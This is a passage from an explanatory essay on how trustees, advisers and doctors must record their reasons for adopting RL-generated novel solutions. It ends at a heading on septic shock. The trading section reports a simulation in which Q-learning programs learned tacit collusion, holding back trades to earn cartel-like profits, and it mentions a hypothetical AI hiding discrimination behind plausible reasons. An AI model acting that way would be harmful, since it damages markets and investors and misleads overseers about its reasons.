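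If trustees volunteer their reasons, a court can examine whether those reasons are sound, so a trustee with a doubtful rationale may be safer saying nothing. That protection is limited. A beneficiary who sues the trustees for bad faith may obtain the papers through ordinary disclosure of evidence, and since 2003 English courts have treated access to trust documents as a matter for their discretion.

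Trustees still have to think about the decision. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a court may undo a decision because the trustees overlooked something important only if their deliberation was so inadequate that it breached their fiduciary duty. Trustees who follow apparently competent professional advice don't breach that duty just because the advice turns out to be wrong. In a second case decided at the same time, trustees had followed a solicitor's mistaken advice about capital gains tax, and the court refused to undo what they had done.

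A trustee who adopts an RL system's proposal may therefore not have to explain it to the beneficiaries, but does have to consider it properly. Asking a qualified adviser to test the proposal would be much better than passing it to a stockbroker unread. The Trustee Act 2000 requires trustees to obtain and consider proper advice before investing, unless they reasonably conclude that they don't need it, and pension trustees must have their advice in writing. The Act defines proper advice as that of a "person" with suitable ability and practical experience, so a trustee who consulted only a model would face the same difficulty as a Delaware director. Prudent trustees would also keep a private note of their deliberations, in case they later have to prove that they considered the proposal.

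### Trading programs that learned to hold back

American brokers are starting to explore AI agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees those brokers, has begun to warn about the risks. Ruppert, writing for FINRA in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, says that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results difficult to trace or explain, and so harder to audit. Ruppert also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets. These warnings come from an annual oversight report that FINRA (2025) issued in December. Neither that report nor Ruppert's piece creates new legal requirements.

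A trading strategy can be hard to explain even when the program behind it is simple. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by RL. In each round, every program receives the asset's true value as input and chooses how much to buy or sell. Other simulated investors also trade, some at random, and a market maker sets the price after receiving the combined orders. The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates an entry whenever the program tries that action there. Each program is rewarded only for its own profit, and the programs can't communicate.

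If informed traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which pushes the price toward the asset's true value and leaves less profit for everyone. The researchers measured how far the programs avoided this with a ratio:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the programs earn what competitors would, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The programs settled at scores well above 0 by trading less on their information than competitors would. As a result, prices could become less informative and the market less liquid.

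A made-up example shows why holding back pays. Two funds know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive result, and the second is what a cartel would choose. But if B buys only 3,000 shares, A can earn more by buying 4,500, so a fund that cared only about today's profit wouldn't stop at 3,000.

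Suppose fund A's RL system stops at 3,000, and the manager writes, "We limited the order to reduce its effect on the price." Smaller orders do get better prices, and any experienced trader would accept the note, but it doesn't explain why the system bought 3,000 shares when 4,500 would have earned more. It also omits that the profit depends on fund B holding back too, so the strategy may stop working if B replaces its software. The SEC expects advisers to consider how a strategy is likely to perform in various market conditions, and this manager wouldn't know that the most important condition was a competitor's behavior.

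Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which their programs learned to avoid heavy trading. The first, which they call "artificial intelligence", arose when there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient. The programs learned to react to the price. When a price move suggested that somebody had traded too heavily, they traded aggressively for a while, which made heavy trading unprofitable. The second, which they call "artificial stupidity", arose when random trading was heavy or prices were more efficient, and it came from a learning error that the programs shared. A large order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and a program that had rated it a bad action rarely tried it again, so it never corrected the error.

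These were simple programs in a simulated market, so the results don't show that real trading firms are colluding in this way. US antitrust law also generally targets agreements between competitors, and the programs made none. But to give an accurate rationale for such a strategy, a firm would have to experiment on it. It could disturb the price in a simulation and see whether its program responds by trading aggressively. That test would miss the learning error, because a program that holds back by mistake wouldn't respond this way. To find the error, the firm would have to place the larger orders that the program had stopped placing and see what they earned.

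## What must a clinician's record show?

Clinicians keep a record for every patient, mainly so that the next clinician can continue the treatment. According to Medical Protection's *Medical records*, a factsheet for doctors, records good enough for this purpose are generally full enough for legal use too. Records of a novel solution may be an exception, because a nurse can give the next dose without knowing why a doctor chose the drug, but a court or a medical regulator may want to know.

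### The ordinary record

The General Medical Council (GMC) sets professional standards for doctors in the UK and can take away their right to practice. Its *Good medical practice* (2023) requires doctors to keep clear, accurate and legible records, written at the time or as soon as possible afterward. A patient's record should usually include the clinical findings, the treatments the doctor proposed or gave, what the doctor told the patient, any relevant concerns the patient raised, and the decisions they reached, but the guidance doesn't list the doctor's reasons among these items.

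Doctors still need reasons, because the same standards require them to base treatment on the best available evidence and to be willing to explain why they offer some options and not others. The GMC's *Recording decisions* adds a practical reason to write more, since an accurate record of the discussion behind a decision will help the doctor justify it later.

In the United States, a federal rule, *Condition of participation* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), requires hospital records to contain information that justifies admitting the patient and keeping them in the hospital, supports the diagnosis, and describes how the patient responded to treatment. This information provides grounds for the patient's care, but it doesn't explain why the doctor chose one drug over another. The rule is stricter about standing orders and electronic protocols, which are ready-made instructions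 for common situations. A hospital may use them only if it can show that they are consistent with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines. A hospital would therefore struggle to turn a novel solution into a protocol, even if a doctor could order the same treatment for one patient.

Doctors also write notes to get paid. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells them in *Evaluation & Management Services* to document an assessment, a plan and the rationale for ordering tests. An older *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* allowed notes to omit that rationale if a reader could easily infer it. A reader could infer why a doctor ordered a blood count for a pale, tired patient, but could not guess that a doctor ordered an unusual test because an RL system needed the result.

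The billing rules for "medical decision making" mostly measure how difficult the doctor's decision was, rather than requiring an account of the reasoning behind it. In the American Medical Association's table *Elements of Medical Decision Making*, the level of decision making depends on two out of three elements: the problems the doctor addressed, the data they reviewed and the risk of the treatment. A doctor could reach a high level by documenting a severe illness and a drug that requires intensive monitoring for toxicity, without explaining why that drug was the right one.

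Medicare also pays only for treatment it considers medically necessary. The *E/M Weekly Tip* (2020) from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims, calls medical necessity the overarching criterion for payment and warns doctors that the volume of documentation shouldn't determine what they bill. Another Palmetto GBA tip says that if Medicare has no specific policy on a treatment, the treatment must be safe and effective, must not be experimental, and must follow accepted standards of medical practice. In *Goodman v. Sullivan* (1989), a patient argued that Medicare was unlawfully controlling the practice of medicine by refusing to pay for methods that doctors didn't yet generally accept, but the appeals court upheld the refusal. A doctor could therefore document a novel solution perfectly and still be unable to bill Medicare for it.

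### A route for unusual treatment

British rules on unlicensed medicines are a good example of how medicine has long permitted unusual treatment. A license specifies what a medicine is for, who can take it and at what dose. In the GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, "unlicensed" covers both medicines with no UK license and licensed medicines that a doctor uses outside those terms. Such use is common in children's medicine, psychiatry and palliative care.

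Suppose Helen, 58, has rheumatoid arthritis that keeps flaring up. An RL system proposes a treatment no doctor has ever tried, in which she switches between two drugs every three weeks, at doses lower than either license allows.

Helen's doctor would first have to assess her and conclude that the unlicensed use is medically necessary to meet her specific needs. The GMC accepts that this can be so when the licensed dose wouldn't meet the patient's need. If the licensed doses have already damaged Helen's liver, the doctor has a reason that applies to her. It wouldn't be enough that the rotation is predicted to work best for the average patient, or that it would be slightly better than the alternatives.

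The doctor must then be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience of using the medicine to show that it is safe and effective, which is the hardest requirement for a novel solution to meet. Doctors may have prescribed both of Helen's drugs for decades, but that experience is little evidence that alternating them at low doses is safe and effective. The system's prediction is some evidence, and its strength depends on how well anyone has tested it. If the evidence is too thin, the doctor could propose a clinical trial, because the GMC also accepts unlicensed prescribing as part of a properly approved research project.

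The doctor must also take responsibility for the prescription and for overseeing Helen's care, including monitoring and follow-up, or arrange for another suitable professional to do so. Follow-up matters more than usual here because nobody knows what side effects to expect in the fourth month.

Finally, doctors must record every medicine they prescribe. If they prescribe an unlicensed medicine and aren't following common practice, they must also record their reasons. They should explain the prescription and their reasons to the patient if the use isn't routine or if suitable licensed alternatives are available. Helen's doctor must therefore record the reasons for the prescription, although a children's doctor who prescribes an adult medicine as most colleagues do needn't.

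These are the doctor's reasons. "The system recommended it" might be an honest answer, but it wouldn't show that the rotation was necessary for Helen or that the evidence was sufficient. The GMC's rules don't require the doctor to find out why the system proposed it, and they apply only to medicines used outside their license. If the system had proposed an odd schedule that stayed within both licenses, the ordinary rules would apply, and those don't list reasons among the things to record.

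### Could a treatment no doctor has used pass in court?

If the rotation harms Helen and she sues, an English court would start with *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and without holding him down, and he suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether to use either precaution. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

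The weakness of this test is that doctors could protect one another by agreeing on something foolish. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, addressed this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to come to Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with breathing difficulties, whose heart then stopped. She said that she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The court held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The judges expected such rejections to be rare, and in this case they accepted the opinion of the doctor's experts.

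Courts haven't read *Bolam* literally, which would condemn every new treatment because there is no existing practice for anyone to accept. In *Simms v Simms* (2002), the families of two young people dying of variant CJD, a brain disease, wanted doctors to try a drug that nobody had tested on people with the disease. The judge allowed it and remarked that nobody would have attempted penicillin or heart transplants if they had waited for full compliance with *Bolam*. Responsible experts were willing to support the attempt, although they couldn't promise it would work. The case was about permission to treat patients who couldn't consent, not about negligence, and the patients had no other hope. Helen has other options, so her doctor would need a stronger justification.

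In *Hepworth v Kerr* (1995), by contrast, the court found an anesthetist negligent. He had lowered a patient's blood pressure far below the usual level to give the surgeon a clear view, and the patient was left partly paralyzed. He had used the technique on about 1,500 people but had never validated it scientifically. The case is an awkward precedent for anyone who trusts an RL system mainly because it has usually worked, since a long run of cases is weak evidence if nobody has looked properly for harm.

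A novel solution could therefore pass if responsible specialists had examined it and could defend it, even if none of them had used it before. Their best defense would be a comparison of risks and benefits, made before the treatment, with evidence for each. A good trial would provide a logical basis even if nobody knew how the system had arrived at the rotation. But if the specialists supported the solution only because of the system's reputation, a judge would have very little logic to analyze.

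### What the patient must know

Doctors used to decide what to tell patients by the *Bolam* standard as well. The UK Supreme Court ended that in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this because she thought most women who knew would ask for a cesarean. The baby was starved of oxygen and was left with severe disabilities.

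The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court added that the *Bolam* test still determines which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor who rejects the system's proposal for Helen doesn't have to offer it to her if responsible colleagues support the rejection.

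A doctor who wants to use it must tell Helen that nobody has taken the drugs this way, that some of the risks are unknown, and that there are licensed alternatives. It is less clear that English law requires the doctor to mention the RL system, but the safest course is to tell her about it. A reasonable patient might well care that the idea came from software, although the source of a proposal isn't itself a risk of the treatment.

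The GMC expects the record to include what the doctor told the patient, so seeking consent may add reasons to notes that would otherwise lack them. These reasons will be the grounds, put in terms Helen can understand. Her signature on a consent form wouldn't show that the conversation took place, and the GMC warns that a form is no substitute for that conversation.

### Following or rejecting the system's advice

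American state medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their federation, the FSMB, gave the boards guidance on AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it wouldn't meet the standard of care. In both cases, the record must show how the doctor used the output.

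This arrangement fits novel solutions badly. The guidance calls for Helen's doctor to write down a reason for choosing ordinary treatment over the rotation. A doctor who gives her the rotation has to record that the system's output was used, but only has to be "prepared" to explain why. The guidance seems written for AI that recommends fairly normal treatment. A sensible doctor would also write down the reasons for following an unusual proposal.

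The FSMB doesn't want boards to ban "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex for people to understand. It accepts that a doctor may not be able to explain step by step how such a system reached its recommendation. But it expects the doctor to give "a reasonable interpretation" of how the system got there and to explain why following or ignoring the recommendation meets the standard of care.

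The doctor has grounds for answering the second part. The first part concerns the system's reasons, and the doctor may be tempted to rationalize. Helen's doctor might write that the system alternates the drugs to stop side effects from building up. Any rheumatologist would find this plausible, but the system may have learned the pattern from a quirk in its training records. The doctor could honestly label the explanation a guess, but a medical board wouldn't learn much from it.

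The FSMB goes further than English law on consent. It says doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, and should obtain consent before using a tool in a patient's care. A doctor must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, so reading out the system's list of risks and benefits isn't enough.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from this category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding FDA guidance last revised on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

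Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a device. It must not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings. It must work with medical information that clinicians ordinarily use, such as a single lab result. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment. And it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

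For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which medical information it takes in, why that information is relevant and how good the data must be;
- in plain language, how the algorithm works in general, what data the developers relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies;
- for the individual patient, the relevant information and anything missing or unexpected in it.

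Developers may take another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. In an FDA example of too little disclosure, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The disclosure is inadequate because clinicians can't tell which information the program uses, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which key variables influenced its recommendation.

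Urgency counts against software because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review its advice. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, and warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician with this bias may follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent use automatically failed the third criterion, and gave urgency a larger role in the fourth. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis remains a device, and a system that times a drug in septic shock, such as OVISS, would almost certainly be one too.

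An RL policy could qualify if the decision is slow enough. Helen's system might use her monthly lab results and her doctor's examination to produce a ranked list that includes the rotation alongside standard treatments. The FDA accepts a ranked list but normally not a single instruction, though it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Its guidance expressly allows AI techniques. The obstacle is the basis for the recommendation. Two of the FDA's three detailed examples of software that meets the fourth criterion rest on practice guidelines or published clinical studies, which a doctor can read. Neither exists for Helen's rotation, so the developers would probably need studies of their own.

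They would also have to show which variables mattered for Helen, which means including the system's reasons. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests, but these would show only whether doctors can understand the display, not whether it accurately reflects the system's reasons.

This determines how the FDA treats the software, but not what Helen's doctor must write in her notes. If the system counts as a device, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it, and doctors can then use it. If it doesn't, having the basis available to review doesn't by itself satisfy any duty the doctor has to document, because someone still has to review it.

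### When clinicians want an explanation

The American Medical Association adopted a policy in June 2025 that clinical AI should be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). Exceptions to explainability should be rare and justified, and they need the same data. A system counts as explainable only if a qualified person can interpret and act on its explanation of how it reached its output. Independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, should judge whether a system meets this standard, because its developer has an interest in concluding that it does.

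The AMA also holds that explainability doesn't replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials, and that a company's trade secrets shouldn't outweigh the need for explainability. The policy leaves limited room for a well-tested system that nobody can explain. It is a professional body's position and doesn't bind doctors or developers.

*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the association decided in June 2026 to work on standards for how decision-support tools attribute and evaluate the evidence behind their recommendations. It will also press for laws requiring AI that acts autonomously in healthcare to have auditable safety data and to be subject to appropriate rules, including rules on documentation.

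Clinicians may not always want an explanation. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Each tried a prototype that showed three fictional patients at low, medium or high risk of *viral failure*, in which treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. The design was based on a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, but the risk levels on the screen were fixed illustrations. The prototype wasn't an RL system and didn't propose treatments.

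In a study by Wu and colleagues, one participant said they would look for an explanation if the predicted risk differed from their own impression of the patient, but probably wouldn't click on it if the two agreed. The researchers conclude that clinicians most want transparency when they disagree with the system. A novel solution almost by definition differs from what the clinician expected, so clinicians would want an explanation for exactly the proposals that are hardest to explain. But a system can also reach the expected answer for a bad reason, and a clinician who checks only surprising answers won't notice. The study had 16 participants and used a mock-up, so it can't establish how common this habit is in practice.

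Participants also differed over how much detail they wanted. One had little interest in how heavily the model weighted each factor. Another wanted a breakdown, so that if homelessness accounted for a large share of a patient's risk, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. Each score in such a breakdown, called an *attribution*, estimates how much an input contributed to the model's output. It doesn't show that housing the patient would prevent viral failure. The model might give weight to homelessness because homeless patients more often miss appointments, in which case a lift to the clinic could help more than an apartment. A clinician who wrote "housing is the main cause of this patient's risk" would be recording the system's reasons as if they were grounds.

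## Does a reason written after the decision count, and do human professionals do better?

Suppose Helen's doctor starts her on the two-drug rotation on a Monday because the licensed doses have damaged her liver and the system has done well in tests. The doctor writes down these reasons on Wednesday. The record is late, but it describes what the doctor really considered.

In June, a small trial shows that the rotation works, and the doctor adds the result to Helen's notes under the June date. The result is a new reason to continue the treatment, but it can't have been a reason for starting it.

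When Helen complains in July, the doctor writes that the purpose of the rotation was to give her liver a rest from each drug in turn. That may be a sound medical argument, but the doctor first thought of it that morning, so the note is a rationalization.

Only the July note misleads anyone, though people might say the doctor wrote all three "after the fact". Without dates, a reader couldn't tell the July note from Wednesday's, which is why audit rules require dates on late additions.

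### The rule for government agencies

American administrative law has the clearest rule against presenting new reasons for a decision as the original ones. The rule binds federal agencies, not doctors or auditors, but courts have explained what it forbids and why in more detail than most professional standards provide.

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganize it. Other preferred shareholders were to receive stock in the new company, but the SEC made the managers give up their shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust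 to make such purchases.

The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. By then the SEC had a better argument, that its long experience with reorganizations showed how much power managers had over them and justified a strict rule. The justices thought the SEC might well be entitled to act for that reason, but its order hadn't relied on it. They judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done" and sent the case back.

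Courts are more forgiving of one another and of Congress. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a law review article, notes that an appeals court may uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons, and that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated. According to the 1943 opinion, an appeals court can decide a legal question itself, so returning the case would waste time. But Congress had given the policy judgment to the SEC, so a court that supplied the missing judgment would be doing the SEC's job.

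Professionals are in a similar position to the SEC. Daniel, the retired teacher, pays for his adviser's judgment. If the adviser never considered whether Daniel might need his savings at short notice, a lawyer who considers it two years later hasn't given him what he paid for.

Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He found the SEC's reasons clear enough and thought the majority was merely making it "use more words". Later events partly supported him. The SEC ruled against the managers again, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The managers gained nothing from their first victory, but the SEC did have to make the judgment that its lawyers had only argued for.

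The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows what an agency can do if its original reasons were insufficient. The case was about DACA, a program that let some 700,000 people without legal status who had come to the United States as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the program solely on the ground that it was illegal. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to improve it. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a new memorandum that repeated Duke's reason and added others, such as the need to send a message that the government enforces immigration law.

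According to the Supreme Court, the department could either expand on Duke's reason for her decision, without adding new reasons, or make a new decision for any reasons, provided it followed the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place and tried to explain it, so the court disregarded the reasons Duke hadn't given.

The government, supported by Justice Kavanaugh, argued that requiring a new decision before considering Nielsen's reasons would be a useless formality. The majority replied that people need to know an agency's reasons in time to respond to them. It also thought that reasons given at the time inspire more confidence than ones that might have been invented for a lawsuit, and that courts and litigants shouldn't have to deal with reasons that keep changing. Kavanaugh argued that the rule restricts only what lawyers say in court, but the majority said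 "the problem is the timing, not the speaker" and applied the rule to officials as well.

The department lost partly because Duke hadn't considered ending the work permits and benefits while still protecting people from deportation. The government argued that it was reasonable to treat the benefits and the protection as linked. The court answered that this might be reasonable, but a valid reason for rejecting an option doesn't show that anybody considered it.

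A professional who adopted a novel solution too quickly benefits from being able to decide again. Suppose Daniel's adviser invested his money in a shipping container fund because the system ranked it first, and wrote that in his file. A year later the adviser studies the fund properly and finds reasons why it suits Daniel. The adviser can then record a new decision, dated that day, to keep the investment for those reasons, though this doesn't repair the original advice. Helen's doctor can also reconsider the rotation at each visit, but a surgeon who has removed a kidney can't decide again whether to remove it.

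Under the Chenery rule, courts mainly compare an agency's later reasons with the ones it stated at the time, so the rule alone won't reveal that an official wrote down a false reason on the day of the decision.

### Do people know their own reasons?

That gap matters more if honest people often get their own reasons wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that they do. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

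Nisbett ran another experiment with Nancy Bellows, in which women read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the details' actual effects on their ratings of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. People who never saw the file and only guessed the effects of such details were about as accurate as the women on both ratings.

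Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons usually infer a plausible one from widely shared theories. Their answers are right when the shared theory fits the case. They also tend to become less accurate over time, because people forget what information they had and fill the gaps with what usually matters.

Critics have disputed this ever since. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have confused a mental process with its causes. On this view, people may be able to observe themselves making a decision even if they don't know what caused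 them to decide that way.

This distinction helps professionals because documentation rules mostly require them to record what they examined and concluded, which they can probably report more accurately than what caused their decision. Similarly, a shopper who doesn't realize that position influenced her choice can still truthfully report that she felt the fabric of each pair.

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave mistaken reasons. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why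 the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 trials. Including switches they reported noticing later, they detected no more than 26%.

In most of the other trials, participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that applied only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Three raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence, without knowing which ones followed a switch. The scores did not differ between real and switched choices.

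A reviewer therefore can't rely on detail or confidence to identify a false reason. Nobody in this experiment had written anything down before the switch, though. A note such as "the blonde one, nice smile" would have exposed many of the false explanations, so a record made at the time of the decision is valuable even if the person is partly guessing at their own motives.

Picking a face in a few seconds is very different from choosing a drug. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to more consequential choices, about investments and pensions, but most choice blindness research concerns ordinary people's preferences rather than professional judgment.

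Nisbett and Wilson discussed some older studies of professionals. Stockbrokers assessed stocks using indicators such as growth potential, then said how heavily they had relied on each. Researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted the brokers' actual assessments. The researchers found serious discrepancies, but almost all studies of this kind, including some of clinical psychologists, also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that these professionals could recite formal rules they had learned about how much each factor should count.

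Auditors also learn rules for weighing evidence, so they may describe their routine judgments fairly well, though this is only an inference from studies of other professions. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, professionals should be least reliable when explaining why they chose a novel solution, because they have learned no rule for it. A doctor who adopted Helen's rotation because the system seemed impressive may sincerely give the usual reasons for changing a drug.

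### How accurate are doctors' notes?

Doctors' notes can be wrong even about things an onlooker can see. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits at two hospitals. The observers recorded audio and noted each step of the physical examination on a checklist. The doctors knew someone was watching them but thought the study was about how they worked. Three other doctors withdrew after learning its real purpose, citing privacy.

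| What the notes recorded | Body systems documented | Confirmed by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Physical examinations that an observer could verify | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The figure in the first row is low partly because doctors often wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 body systems. Ignoring that phrase raises it to 54.2%.

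The errors were mostly in the less relevant parts of the notes. When patients came in with abdominal or urinary problems, observers did not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that area, but 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that these sections were prone to error because doctors often let software fill in the text. They noted that Medicare had tied payment to documentation since 1995.

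Nine trainees from one program can't represent all doctors, and the study tested records of actions rather than reasons. Still, it suggests that human records may fall well short of what the rules demand. It is also a reason for caution about software that drafts a rationale for every treatment, because a doctor who leaves an unperformed ear examination in the notes may also leave in a reason that nobody considered.

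### Is it a double standard?

If people misdescribe their own reasons, it can seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that some proposed rules for AI are too strict. They support a right to an explanation but object to demands that it reveal a system's internal workings. The human brain is also largely a black box, and a loan officer may favor well-dressed applicants without realizing it. When officials justify an action, they cite their beliefs and goals, usually in a few sentences, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form.

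They are right that a list of a neural network's settings would be useless to Helen's doctor, but a short explanation in ordinary language can still be false. They favor sentences like "The system proposed the rotation to protect her liver," which would mislead the doctor if the system had ignored her liver tests. We can ask whether that sentence is true without describing the network's internal workings.

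A research team quoted in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, argues that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans may harm society. The magazine cautions that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. For a treatment no doctor has tried, that evidence may not exist yet.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. People's hidden processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems differ in their goals and training data and change quickly. Hill's examples range from an AI that destroys humanity to one that invents new forms of discrimination and hides them behind plausible reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in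 *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, in two kinds of situation.

Hill's argument is especially strong for novel solutions. If one rheumatologist writes "changed drugs because of liver damage", another can assume a lot about what the writer knew and which dangers they would have avoided. A reader who makes the same assumptions about an RL system may be badly wrong. The system that recommended containers to Daniel rated them nearly risk-free only because the fund's recorded value rarely changed.

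Another common reply is that people can be held to account. A medical board can question Helen's doctor and take away the doctor's license. But questioning may only produce more of the confident explanations that Johansson and colleagues heard, unless the board can check the answers against other evidence, such as lab results or an earlier note. The threat of losing a license encourages doctors to check their grounds before they act, but it doesn't give them better insight into their own minds. The board can also question and punish a doctor who adopts a system's proposal, so this reply is much stronger against systems that act with no professional in charge.

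A better reason to be stricter with machines is that many hospitals can repeat the same error. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug might give it to 40 patients a year. If 500 hospitals use a system with the same flaw, and each treats 40 such patients a year, the mistake reaches 20,000 people a year. A second opinion from another of these hospitals may repeat the mistake.

In one respect, though, a machine's reasons are easier to investigate than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first time, but an engineer can rerun Daniel's system with the same client and market, changing only the container fund's price history so that it rises and falls like a share price. If the system stops recommending the fund, the steady price was one of its reasons for recommending the fund to Daniel.

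Changing one input may create a case unlike anything in the system's training, and the result can show that the input mattered but not why. If the system makes random choices, the engineer has to run it many times. Even so, it is reasonable to apply a modest double standard and expect this check of machines, because rerunning a decision is often easy for a machine and impossible for a person. The advisory firm would have to keep the version of the system that made the recommendation, along with the data it received. If the firm has replaced the system by the time Daniel complains, it may have little besides the adviser's notes and memory.

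## What happened when reinforcement learning proposed a different treatment for septic shock?

Helen's rotation is fictional, but RL has also proposed changes to the treatment of real patients. One well-studied example is the treatment of septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall so far that organs begin to fail. Doctors raise the pressure with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. If that isn't enough, they may add a second drug, vasopressin, but the best time to add it is uncertain. Some doctors wait until the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min).

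### A rule for starting vasopressin

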